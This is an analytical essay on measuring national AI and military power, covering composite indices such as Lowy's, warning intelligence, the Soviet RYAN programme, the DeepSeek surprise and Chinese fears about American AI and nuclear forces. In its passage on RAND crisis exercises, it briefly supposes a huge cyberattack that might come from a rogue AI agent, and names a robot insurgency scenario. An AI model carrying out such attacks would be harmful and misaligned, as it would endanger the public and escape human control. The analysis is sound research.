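An analyst can start by asking how hard a claim would be to fake. A company can cheaply film a drone swarm's one good flight, but delivering 10,000 working drones to a customer costs the same whatever the company's motive. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Outsiders have tested the model and found it competent, a result Meituan could hardly have faked. But the test scores do not show which chips it used, and a company with smuggled Nvidia chips would have a good reason to credit Chinese ones.

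Evidence from other sources can help to settle such a question. Cunningham checks Meituan's account as follows:

- The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Meituan said that its chips had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128, but fits the 910B, which has 64.
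- If 910Bs ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, with allowance for interruptions, training would take about 1.7 million chip-days, or 34 days on 50,000 chips.

The account is consistent, but most of the numbers come from Meituan and Huawei, so unlike the Soviet tail numbers, they don't provide an independent check. Sales figures provide some outside support, since Huawei probably shipped more than 250,000 910Bs in 2024, enough for Meituan to have obtained 50,000. A photograph or power record of the datacentre would be better evidence.

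Claims also deserve more trust when the claimant has more to lose from being caught lying. A company that misleads investors risks lawsuits and action by regulators, so its financial filings are usually more trustworthy than its advertisements. The threat does not always deter deception. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had said that the software eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Admissions that hurt the person making them, such as the Russian researcher's report on the Uran-9, are more credible.

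Missing evidence counts against a claim if someone would probably have seen traces of it were it true. By August 1958 American intelligence had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier's company reckoned that a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for service, so he concluded that the CIA was missing tests. However, an American radar in Turkey was watching both Soviet test ranges, so the better conclusion was that the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers, then argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries, a claim that photographs showing no missiles could not disprove.

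How much an analyst can learn from finding no evidence of a weapon depends on how likely she was to find evidence if the weapon existed. Suppose she thinks a rival is equally likely to have six secret missile bases or none, and satellites have photographed a random half of the possible sites. If she would recognise any base in the photographs, the chance of missing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. Finding none should therefore lower her estimate that the bases exist from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent. If she is instead looking for a secret cyber weapon that has only a 10 percent chance of leaving a visible trace, finding nothing should lower her estimate only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

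## Composite indices of national AI power

A composite index weights several indicators and adds them into a single score. A government that tracks chips, contracts, drones and doctrine separately may want such a score to judge who is ahead. The scores are easy to quote and to follow from year to year, but few readers examine the choices behind them, such as how much weight each indicator gets.

### How an index is built

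The builder of an index chooses the components, puts them on a common scale, decides how much each should count and combines them. A common scale is necessary because nobody can add chips to soldiers. The Asia Power Index of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares each country with the best and worst performers, as Patton and Sato (2025), in *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report*, explain. In its usual form, the calculation is

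score = 100 × (country's value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)

Two defensible ways of scaling the same data can give a country very different scores. Suppose an index used the customs data that put 72 percent of recently added compute in the United States and 10 percent in China. If the index scales these shares linearly from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, and the lowest has practically none, the United States scores 100 and China 14. If it takes logarithms first, so that every tenfold increase in compute counts equally, and the lowest country has 0.01 percent, China scores 78.

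This kind of scale also hides the leader's growth, because the leader always scores 100. If American compute doubled and China's stayed the same, China's score on the first scale would fall from 14 to 7.

Weights can decide who comes first. In this invented example, country A is strong in compute and country B in production.

| Country | Compute | Adoption | Production | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
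|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60.0 | 72 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 90 | 66.7 | 56 |

If adoption and production split the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever compute counts for more than about 41 percent. Whether compute should count for that much cannot be determined from the data. An analyst might weight it that heavily if they expect a contest of cyber operations, but would not if they expect a long war of drones and missiles.

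### The main indices and their scores

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares countries on AI research, investment, talent, infrastructure, policy, responsible AI and public opinion. Users can change the weights. The Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise started in 2019, groups its indicators under implementation, innovation and investment. Tortoise bought The Observer newspaper in 2025, and the index is now named after it.

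Lowy's index measures general influence in Asia rather than AI. It combines 131 indicators for 27 countries and territories into eight measures. Economic capability and military capability each count for 17.5 percent of the overall score, and economic relationships count for 15 percent. Resilience, future resources, defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence count for 10 percent each.

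The much older Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded in 1963. CINC is the equally weighted average of a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel.

| Index | Date | United States | China |
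|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2024 data | 78.6 | 37.0 |
| Tortoise | 2024 edition | 100 | 54 |
| Lowy, overall | 2026 edition | 78.9 | 73.6 |
| Lowy, military capability only | 2026 edition | 87.4 | 72.1 |
| CINC | 2016 data | about a seventh of the world total | over a fifth of the world total |

Tortoise sets the leader at 100, so its scores have the weakness described above. China's score fell from about 62 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, possibly because the United States grew faster or because Tortoise changed its list of indicators.

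### Lowy's 2026 result

In November 2026 Lowy put the American lead over China at 5.3 points, down from 6.7 in 2025 and the smallest since the index began in 2018. According to The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia's power balance* (2026), Lowy's researchers attributed this more to American mistakes than to Chinese advances. They said the war with Iran had used up American missiles, drawn forces away from Asia and damaged American influence. The United States had also held fewer exercises and defence talks with Australia, Japan and South Korea. Marston and Sato (2026) write in *United States stumbles* that tariffs and President Trump's description of a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan as a "good negotiating chip" did further damage.

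The component scores suggest that the American total fell more because of lower diplomatic influence than because of lower military capability. HK01's *亞洲實力指數2026* (2026) reports that the American score for diplomatic influence fell by six points, to 76.7. If Lowy kept its 2025 weights, that fall accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 points the United States lost overall. With the same weights, the fall in military capability from 88.9 to 87.4 accounts for less than 0.3.

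The military score by itself is therefore a better guide to the military balance. The American lead on that score fell from 18.3 points to 15.3 in a year, and it had been 27 in 2018, according to 72news.ru's *Lowy Institute* (2026). The overall score can move the other way, as it did in the 2024 edition, when the United States widened its overall lead while losing ground in military capability (Lowy Institute, 2024).

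Most of the overall US lead comes from alliances. In 2025 the United States scored 81.4 for defence networks and China scored 18.9. Defence networks had a weight of 10 percent, so the difference contributed 6.25 points to a total lead of just under 6.8. Without defence networks, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100 percent, the US lead would have been 0.6 points. China would have ranked first if seven percentage points of weight had been moved from defence networks to economic relationships, where it led by 95.6 to 56.8.

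Patton and Sato say their sensitivity analysis found that the data affect the rankings more than the weights do. That may well be true of most of the 27 places, since no reasonable weighting would put Laos above Japan, but it is not true of the widely reported gap between the top two.

### What the indices leave out

To support a judgement about the military balance, an index of national AI power would have to cover both AI and military strength, and none of these four does so adequately. Stanford and Tortoise did not design their indices to measure military strength, so a country could triple its output of attack drones, or fire most of its missiles, with little effect on its score in either. CINC includes military spending and personnel but nothing about AI.

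Lowy's measure of military capability has 22 indicators, including tanks, warships, submarines, fighters and missile launchers. None specifically measures AI, drones or munitions stocks. For naval firepower, Lowy counts the launch cells on ships and submarines, so a fleet that had fired every missile would keep its score. The depleted American stocks could still have lowered the 2026 result, because Lowy also surveys experts on matters such as readiness for sustained operations. Lowy may also have added an indicator since 2025.

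Nine of the 22 indicators come from these expert surveys, and Lowy averages the answers over two years. If experts' rating of a country's command and control dropped from 70 to 50 in one year, the index would show 60. Averaging smooths out brief swings in opinion, but it also makes the index slower to show a real decline. An index built this way would reflect the disruption from the PLA's purges late, and only if the experts noticed it.

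The closest thing to a measure of AI compute in Lowy's index is the number of supercomputers a country has in the world's top 500. If the indicators within each group count equally, this makes up about 0.4 percent of the total, compared with about 0.7 percent for skyscrapers in a country's financial capital, which Lowy counts towards cultural influence.

The part of the Lowy index most relevant to a war over Taiwan is probably Asian military posture, the ability to deploy forces quickly in the region and keep them there. China took the lead on this measure in 2024 and was still ahead in 2026. Posture makes up a tenth of the military capability score and therefore 1.75 percent of the overall score.

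### Do the indices agree?

The Stanford and Tortoise indices both rank the United States first and China second, with China scoring about half as much. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measures would provide, because both rely heavily on the same kinds of data, such as research output and private investment, and would share any errors in them. They disagree on lower ranks, with Stanford placing India third on its 2024 data and Tortoise's 2024 edition placing Singapore third and India tenth.

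Half the score also does not mean half the capability, because the two AI indices add up companies, investors, universities and laws. A country can trail badly on those and still have a few excellent developers. Chinese models, for example, are only months behind American ones.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) reverses the order of the top two, ranking China above the United States, because it gives steel output and population each as much weight as military spending. China makes more than half the world's steel and has four times as many people as the United States. Steel output is a poor proxy for a state's ability to build target-recognition software, though it was a sensible one for military strength in 1914, when armies fought with heavy guns and navies with battleships.

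### Predicting disputes and wars

The AI indices are too recent to test against the results of great-power wars, but researchers have tested the older measures on two centuries of conflict. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and other gross indicators exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries because they count a country's resources without subtracting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Nineteenth-century China had a huge economy and army but repeatedly lost to smaller powers, partly because most of its output went to subsistence and many of its soldiers were fighting rebellions.

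Net resources are hard to measure directly, so Beckley used a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. He found that it predicted the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers better than gross indicators did. Substituting it for the usual measures in recently published studies improved the statistical fit in most of them. Adjusted for price differences, China's GDP in 2025 was about $41 trillion and that of the United States about $31 trillion. But GDP per person was roughly $29,000 in China and $90,000 in the United States, so the proxy is more than twice as high for the United States.

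Other work supports Beckley's criticism of CINC more clearly than it supports his formula. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), found that the ratio of two states' CINC scores predicted the outcomes of disputes barely better than guessing. A machine-learning model using the same six components did much better. CINC's poor performance is therefore partly due to how it combines its components, not only to its failure to subtract costs.

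Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz (2020) proposed another way to subtract those costs, by deducting from GDP a subsistence allowance of about $3 per person per day. On the 2025 figures, this puts China ahead, with about $39.5 trillion to the United States' $30.6 trillion. Two reasonable net measures therefore give different answers about which country is stronger.

Beckley's formula can also give the losing side a higher score. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for 1890 put China's economy at about five times the size of Japan's. The formula reduces China's advantage to less than three to one, but China still scores higher, and it lost its war with Japan in 1895. Measures of resources also can't show how much each side cares about winning. The United States failed to defeat North Vietnam despite being far ahead on both gross and net measures.

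Beckley's idea of measuring net resources is more useful for AI than his formula. A net count of a country's compute would leave out the chips it could not take from banks, hospitals and other civilian users without serious harm. Two countries with the same total compute could have very different amounts to spare in a war.

### When averaging fails

An average is a reasonable summary of a country's long-term general strength. Over ten or twenty years, a country can use money to fix a weak component, for example by building factories with wealth from software. Averaging also reduces the effect of errors in individual indicators, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

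In a war that starts next month, strength in one area often cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose that country A in the example above loses all its production and cannot replace any missiles. With weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent, its score falls from 72 to 64, still well above B's 56. A military planner would find this absurd, because compute cannot replace missiles.

Multiplying the components solves part of the problem. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. But the scaling formula gives the lowest-ranked country on a component a zero even if it has a modest capability, and its overall score would then be zero despite its other strengths. Another option is to use only the lowest component. Before A lost its production, this would have given both countries 40, drawing attention to A's factories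 and B's shortage of compute but ignoring everything else the two countries had.

None of these formulas can show whether a component is indispensable. A state without munitions factories may have large stocks of munitions or an ally willing to supply them, so an analyst has to judge this separately for each war.

### Measures of agentic AI power

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measures for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals on their own. They compare AI models to combat aircraft, which analysts sort into generations because a few recent ones can beat many old ones. Their profile of a nation's power consists of four numbers:

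- its total compute for running agentic AI, in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second)
- how many frontier models it has in the latest generation
- how many it has in the last three generations
- how many it has in all generations

The four numbers stay separate, so nobody has to decide how many old models count as much as one new one. A second pair of measures gives the shares of the compute and the models that the nation itself controls. Control matters because a foreign supplier can cut off access and an enemy can attack datacentres abroad. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates with drones.

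The measures, which Clancy and Naugle describe as notional, would be hard to apply today. IFP's estimate of China's compute, 4.6 million H100e, comes to about 4.5 zettaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. China's own share is 78 percent counting every chip inside the country, but 37 percent counting only Chinese-made chips. Generations of aircraft are easier to tell apart than generations of models, and ten similar chatbots from competing companies may be able to do little more than one of them. The profile also leaves out weapons, munitions and trained units, so by itself it cannot show who would win a war.

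Unlike the averaged indices, the underlying model treats chips, electricity, water and skilled people as limits, any of which can stop growth when it runs short. A country might have a million AI chips that need 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling, but a grid that can supply only 0.7. An index that gave it 100 for chips and 50 for power would average these to 75, although only half the chips could run.

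## Warning intelligence for a sudden AI-based military advantage

Composite indices change slowly, so they would be of little use to a government that feared its rival would gain an advantage within months. For such threats, intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts watch a fixed list of signs and try to alert leaders in time to act.

### How indications and warning works

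Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who worked on warning through much of the Cold War, described the method in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. A shortened version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002. Analysts begin with a scenario, such as an invasion, and work out what the enemy would have to do first. An invading army needs fuel, ammunition and hospital beds near the border. For each step, they list observable signs. A warning staff can also set a threshold for each sign and agree on a response beforehand, so that leaders have a starting point in a crisis.

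The table applies this to an invented scenario in which a rival uses a new AI model to disable military networks in the first hours of a war.

| Necessary step | Observable sign | Threshold | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a much better cyber model | A developer withholds a model after testing it | An outside test shows that it can beat an active security team | Search one's own networks with the best model available |
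| Give the model to an intelligence agency | Officials use it before customers do | Two unconnected sources report this | Move intelligence collectors onto the agency |
| Get into the target networks | Defenders find intruders | The same unknown technique turns up in three separate networks | Replace passwords and hunt for hidden access |
| Prepare forces to exploit the failure | Units rehearse attacks on an enemy without communications | Rehearsals coincide with unusual movements of munitions | Test backup communications and quietly disperse forces |

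Grabo warned against treating such a list as a scorecard. She regarded a warning as a judgement about probability, based on the enemy's aims as well as its preparations, and thought it was useless until leaders understood it.

Even a very good warning sign can mislead. The Soviet armed forces normally helped bring in the harvest. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they stopped in the early 1980s, for the first time since the months before they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. No invasion followed this time, and the Board concluded that Soviet leaders were afraid of being attacked.

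### Why AI strains the method

Warning would be less clear-cut in practice than it looks in the table. A new cyber capability needs few physical preparations, and the private company that develops it may know about it months before its own government does. Most of the signs have low diagnostic value because developers often withhold models for civilian reasons and criminals also break into networks.

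Analysts also have no earlier cases to learn from. Nobody has yet gained a sudden military advantage through AI, so every probability is a guess, whereas analysts of invasions can study dozens of cases to see how often armies called up reservists beforehand. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, describe a milder version of this problem for warning in general: wars and coups are rare, the data on them are inconsistent, and much depends on individuals' decisions, which can be impulsive. They found no AI system that could reliably predict such events, but they expect AI to become useful for tracking indicators and working out what might happen after a shock.

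### How much one sign proves

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival is about to gain a sudden advantage at 2 percent. She then sees a sign that appears in 80 percent of cases where a rival is about to gain one and 10 percent of cases where it is not. In 10,000 such situations, the rival would be about to gain an advantage in 200. The sign would appear in 160 of those and in 980 of the other 9,800, so seeing it raises the probability to 160 ÷ 1,140, or about 14 percent.

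A second sign of the same quality, independent of the first, would appear in 128 of those 160 real cases and 98 of the 980 false ones. The probability would then be 128 ÷ 226, or about 57 percent. If the analyst looked for the second sign and did not find it, the probability would fall to 3.5 percent.

Two reports are often less independent than they appear. Two newspapers may have quoted the same official, or two allied agencies may be relying on the same defector. Suppose, once the first report is out, the second follows in 95 percent of true cases and 80 percent of false ones. The second report then raises the probability only from 14 percent to 16 percent.

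The starting estimate matters just as much. An analyst who began at 0.2 percent would reach only 11 percent after two independent signs. She and a colleague who began at 2 percent would have no good way to settle their disagreement, because there are no earlier cases to go by.

Long lists of warning signs also produce false alarms. An agency that watches 40 independent signs, each of which appears 10 percent of the time when nothing is wrong, will see an average of four in safe conditions. The chance of seeing none is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, so an official who expects an attack will nearly always have some evidence for it.

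### The Soviet RYAN programme

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a speech in which he made it the KGB's main objective "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The resulting programme was called RYAN (VRYAN in the American report), from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It combined a worldwide search for signs of such preparations with a computer model of relative power, which the KGB had been running since 1979.

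The Board describes the model as a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data current, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received monthly results. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, and preferably 70, but dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

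A partly censored passage adds that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based plans on the model and did not know how much the results influenced Soviet leaders. It suspected they took the model seriously, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

RYAN's model was a composite index with an alarm threshold of 40. Because the American score was fixed at 100, American growth of 12.5 percent would have lowered a Soviet score of 45 to the threshold without any Soviet decline (45 ÷ 1.125 = 40). The score also had little to do with whether a surprise attack would succeed, which depended on how many Soviet weapons would survive it. The Board estimated that Soviet forces could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. That is about 1,500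 nuclear warheads, enough to destroy every large American city.

The search for signs was badly planned. Andropov set up a special institute to run it and refused its requests for more time. Some officers thought this made the instructions worse. KGB stations in the West had to watch the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because the rich might hide their valuables before a war.

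Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how the programme reinforced Moscow's fears. Officers sent in alarming reports that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more. It was in effect counting many reports as independent evidence when its own order had prompted them all. According to a secret American estimate of 1988, quoted by the Board, the computer model's results may also have added to the KGB's sense of urgency.

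The Americans also contributed to Soviet fears of an attack. The FBI noted that some material American agencies passed to Moscow through double agents could have suggested preparations for a first strike. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. It was part of a larger series of manoeuvres for which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

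Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because he knew nothing of the Soviet fears. If he had recommended raising readiness, the KGB might have received its first genuine sign of American preparations.

Historians still dispute how dangerous the episode was, and a 2021 article in War on the Rocks questions whether the world came to the brink of nuclear war. Soviet leaders took expensive precautions, such as keeping missile submarines ready to fire at much shorter notice, which is fairly strong evidence that they were frightened. The evidence that they were close to attacking is much weaker, since they never put all their forces on alert.

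American analysts made a different mistake. In May 1984 they declared firmly that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent war, although they admitted knowing little about how those leaders made decisions. Earlier, when they had no information about a Soviet unit's readiness, they had apparently assumed that its readiness had not changed.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good models still needed so many chips. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, notes that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

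The article lists several signs that were public beforehand:

- Chinese media had published glowing profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, describing its ambition to build AGI and its office of 1,950 square metres.
- The city of Hangzhou, where the company has its headquarters, offered developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards the cost of compute.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times.
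- Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024.

Most of these signs look more impressive in hindsight than they would have at the time. Many Chinese start-ups had flattering press coverage and subsidies, and most of them never surprised anyone. The SemiAnalysis articles were better evidence, because they came from specialists who had picked DeepSeek out. The best sign was the V3 technical report, publicly available in English a month before the market fell, in which DeepSeek stated how many chips it had used and for how long.

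The information was available, but apparently nobody turned it into a warning that leaders took in. The Cipher Brief gives two reasons: the intelligence agencies devoted most of their resources to traditional threats, and their officers had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to American companies, because the agencies treated such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. The people best able to judge the V3 report worked at those companies, though many leading developers were also surprised.

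Another likely reason is that no one had listed a cheap and capable Chinese model as a warning sign. If a warning staff had written down beforehand that it would alert the White House when a Chinese developer came close to the best American models with a tenth of the compute, the V3 report would have given it a reason to do so. This is partly speculation, because the agencies' work is secret and they may have sent warnings that leaders ignored, though by Grabo's standard that would still have been a failure.

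In their March 2025 public threat assessment, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That may well be true, but it describes an aim, and leaders need to know which events would show that China was about to achieve it.

DeepSeek's release did not itself change the military balance. A developer that had built an equally surprising cyber model for the PLA would have had strong reasons not to publish a technical report, so intelligence analysts could find it much harder to warn of such a model.

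### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run exercises to study what leaders would want to know in an AI crisis. In each one, 10 to 16 people with relevant careers play senior American officials for two hours and advise the president on how to respond (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario, played six times, in which American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who expected the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others, who were more worried about the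 safety of AGI, favoured an understanding with China.

The players had read the same intelligence and still disagreed, so a more accurate report on the Chinese programme would not have settled their argument. They also needed to judge what AGI would do for its owner. Many of them wanted the government to be able to make that judgement quickly, which requires analysts to start work before a crisis.

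RAND ran the exercise described by Smith and colleagues four times. In it, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. Players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A warning list that helps detect an attack but not identify the attacker could therefore lead to the wrong response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a third scenario, about biological threats, again asked for better monitoring and early warning.

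These exercises are good evidence of what leaders would ask, but weaker evidence of what they would do, because the players had no time to prepare and nothing to lose.

### Chinese fears about American AI

A state also needs to know how its rival sees the balance. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which describe growing concern that American AI could endanger China's nuclear forces. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports that in one of these studies, two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to decide on nuclear use from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted in 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, said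 China feared that the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place.

China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* gives estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads, 3,700 American and 4,400 Russian. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of each country's warheads, Russia would have 220 left and China 31, and missile defences might stop some of China's.

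As La Nouvelle Tribune points out, the investigation does not show that American AI can find Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers also have an interest in stressing threats that their own institutes study. China has built about 320 new missile silos and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July, which fits the fears in the studies. But Xi began expanding the nuclear force about a decade ago, before most of the recent progress in AI.

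Exaggerated fears can affect what a state does. In 1983 the Soviet Union feared that new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 km, but its real range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases. China could similarly overestimate American software, whose performance is much harder to check than a missile's range.

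Some Chinese researchers also worry about their own side's systems. Actualno reports warnings that AI could spread false information and that commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. An AI system that scored the American threat every hour could have RYAN's faults and give people less time to notice them.

Governments have done little about this so far. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no official talks on AI's role followed. Clubic reports that on 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day the American treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI.

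### The cost of a false alarm

A state that believes its rival is about to disarm it may attack first. War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) argues that AI could help commanders anticipate a nuclear strike and so pre-empt it faster, though better information could also give them more time to think.

Whether it is wise to act on a warning depends on more than its probability. The Board recommended giving each explanation of the evidence two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, propaganda might have seemed the most likely explanation of Soviet behaviour. But it would have been far more dangerous to wrongly reject the explanation that the Soviets were genuinely afraid, because the United States might then have carried on with exercises that looked like preparations for war.

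A simple formula includes the cost of acting as well. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *M* the harm if the state ignores a real threat, *A* the harm that remains if it acts against a real threat, and *F* the harm if it acts against a threat that does not exist. Acting is better if

*p*(*M* − *A*) > (1 − *p*)*F*

The harms in this table are invented, with *M* set at 100.

| Response | *A* | *F* | Worth doing if *p* is above |
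|---|---|---|---|
| Search one's own networks for intruders | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Put nuclear forces on public alert | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| Attack first | 90 | 90 | 90% |

One sign puts the probability at 14 percent, which clearly justifies a search of the networks but not the other responses. Two independent signs raise it to 57 percent, which would also justify the alert. But if both signs came from the same source, the true probability would be about 16 percent and the alert would be a mistake. The rival might think the alert was preparation for an attack and raise its own readiness, which would then look like a third sign. Attacking the rival would be unjustified in all these cases, mainly because a nuclear-armed rival could probably still retaliate.

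Leaders who expect AI to give its first owner overwhelming power would set *M* far above *A*, which would lower the threshold for attacking. If they put *M* at 300, an attack would seem worthwhile at 30 percent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard that expectation as a serious danger in itself. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, based on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In the formula, such preparations reduce *M*. If backup networks and well-hidden submarines lowered it from 100 to 92, an attack would make sense only above about 98 percent, and leaders could wait for better evidence.

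## Which indicators lead and which lag

The earlier an indicator moves, the longer leaders can wait for better evidence. Nobody has measured the time between a change in any indicator and an AI-driven shift in the military balance between great powers, because no such shift has happened yet. Analysts can measure parts of that time, such as how long a datacentre takes to build, but have to estimate the rest.

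### Published sets of indicators

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for companies by JPMorganChase's Center for Geopolitics, compares the United States and China in seven areas: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, energy, socioeconomic effects, and military and security affairs. It assesses which country leads in each area and which way the advantage is moving, and lists developments to watch.

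The military watchlist has three items: datacentres in space, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the spread of AI with both civilian and military uses. It leaves out drone and missile production, training and exercises. This is a serious gap even on the bank's own view. The bank found no decisive shift in the military balance by May 2026, but thought AI was producing advantages that build up slowly in intelligence, logistics and decision-making. Such advantages would show up in training and exercises.

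In a RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues call for a dashboard that tracks more than compute and benchmark scores. It would add AI's contribution to AI research, developers' test results for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, and, where possible, the use of AI agents in critical work. The dashboard could help warn of a sudden gain in cyber capability, but it would not cover weapons contracts, factories or doctrine.

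The RAND review also rates compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, meaning that the data are consistent and come from independent sources. The rating does not measure how accurately the signals predict events, so chip purchases can be robust and still have low diagnostic value for war.

### Measured lead times

The time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years among the large American datacentres that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, though some of those dates were forecasts. The shortest time, 12 months for Colossus 2, was xAI's projection and implied that the site would reach one gigawatt in February 2026. In September, Epoch AI's ranking of the largest datacentres still listed it at about 946 megawatts. When a building's opening date is unclear, Epoch AI normally assumes that it starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

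Getting power to a datacentre can take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a typical American datacentre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the average wait for power is four years. A developer who wants both ready at the same time would have to request power at least two years before clearing land, so requests to utilities could give earlier warning than satellite images. But a request commits the developer to little, and xAI avoided some of the wait by installing gas turbines. Plans can change even after construction starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas.

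Weapons usually take much longer. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, puts the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years and projects that it will rise. The Pentagon has a faster procedure with a target of five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

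The time it takes to develop and field drones varies widely. The Navy chose Boeing's MQ-25 tanker drone in 2018, and GAO still assesses the programme. The Pentagon's Replicator programme fielded hundreds of drones in about two years. Russia took about two and a half years to take its jet-powered Gerans from experiments to mass production.

In one well-known case of secret research, American physicists began holding back papers on fission in 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb.

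### Rating the indicators

In the table, lead time is the time between the sign and a possible change in the military balance. M marks an estimate based partly on a measured interval, and J marks one based entirely on judgement. Ease of faking is how easily a state or company could produce the sign without the capability behind it. Each sign's diagnostic value is rated for the kind of shift where it is most useful.

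| Indicator | Typical lead time | Diagnostic value | Ease of observation | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and new datacentres | 2–6 years (M) | Low: civilian AI needs them too | High: sales records and satellite images | Low: they cost billions |
| Automation of AI research | 1–3 years (J) | Low to medium: every developer wants it | Low: the evidence is inside companies | High: companies mostly grade themselves |
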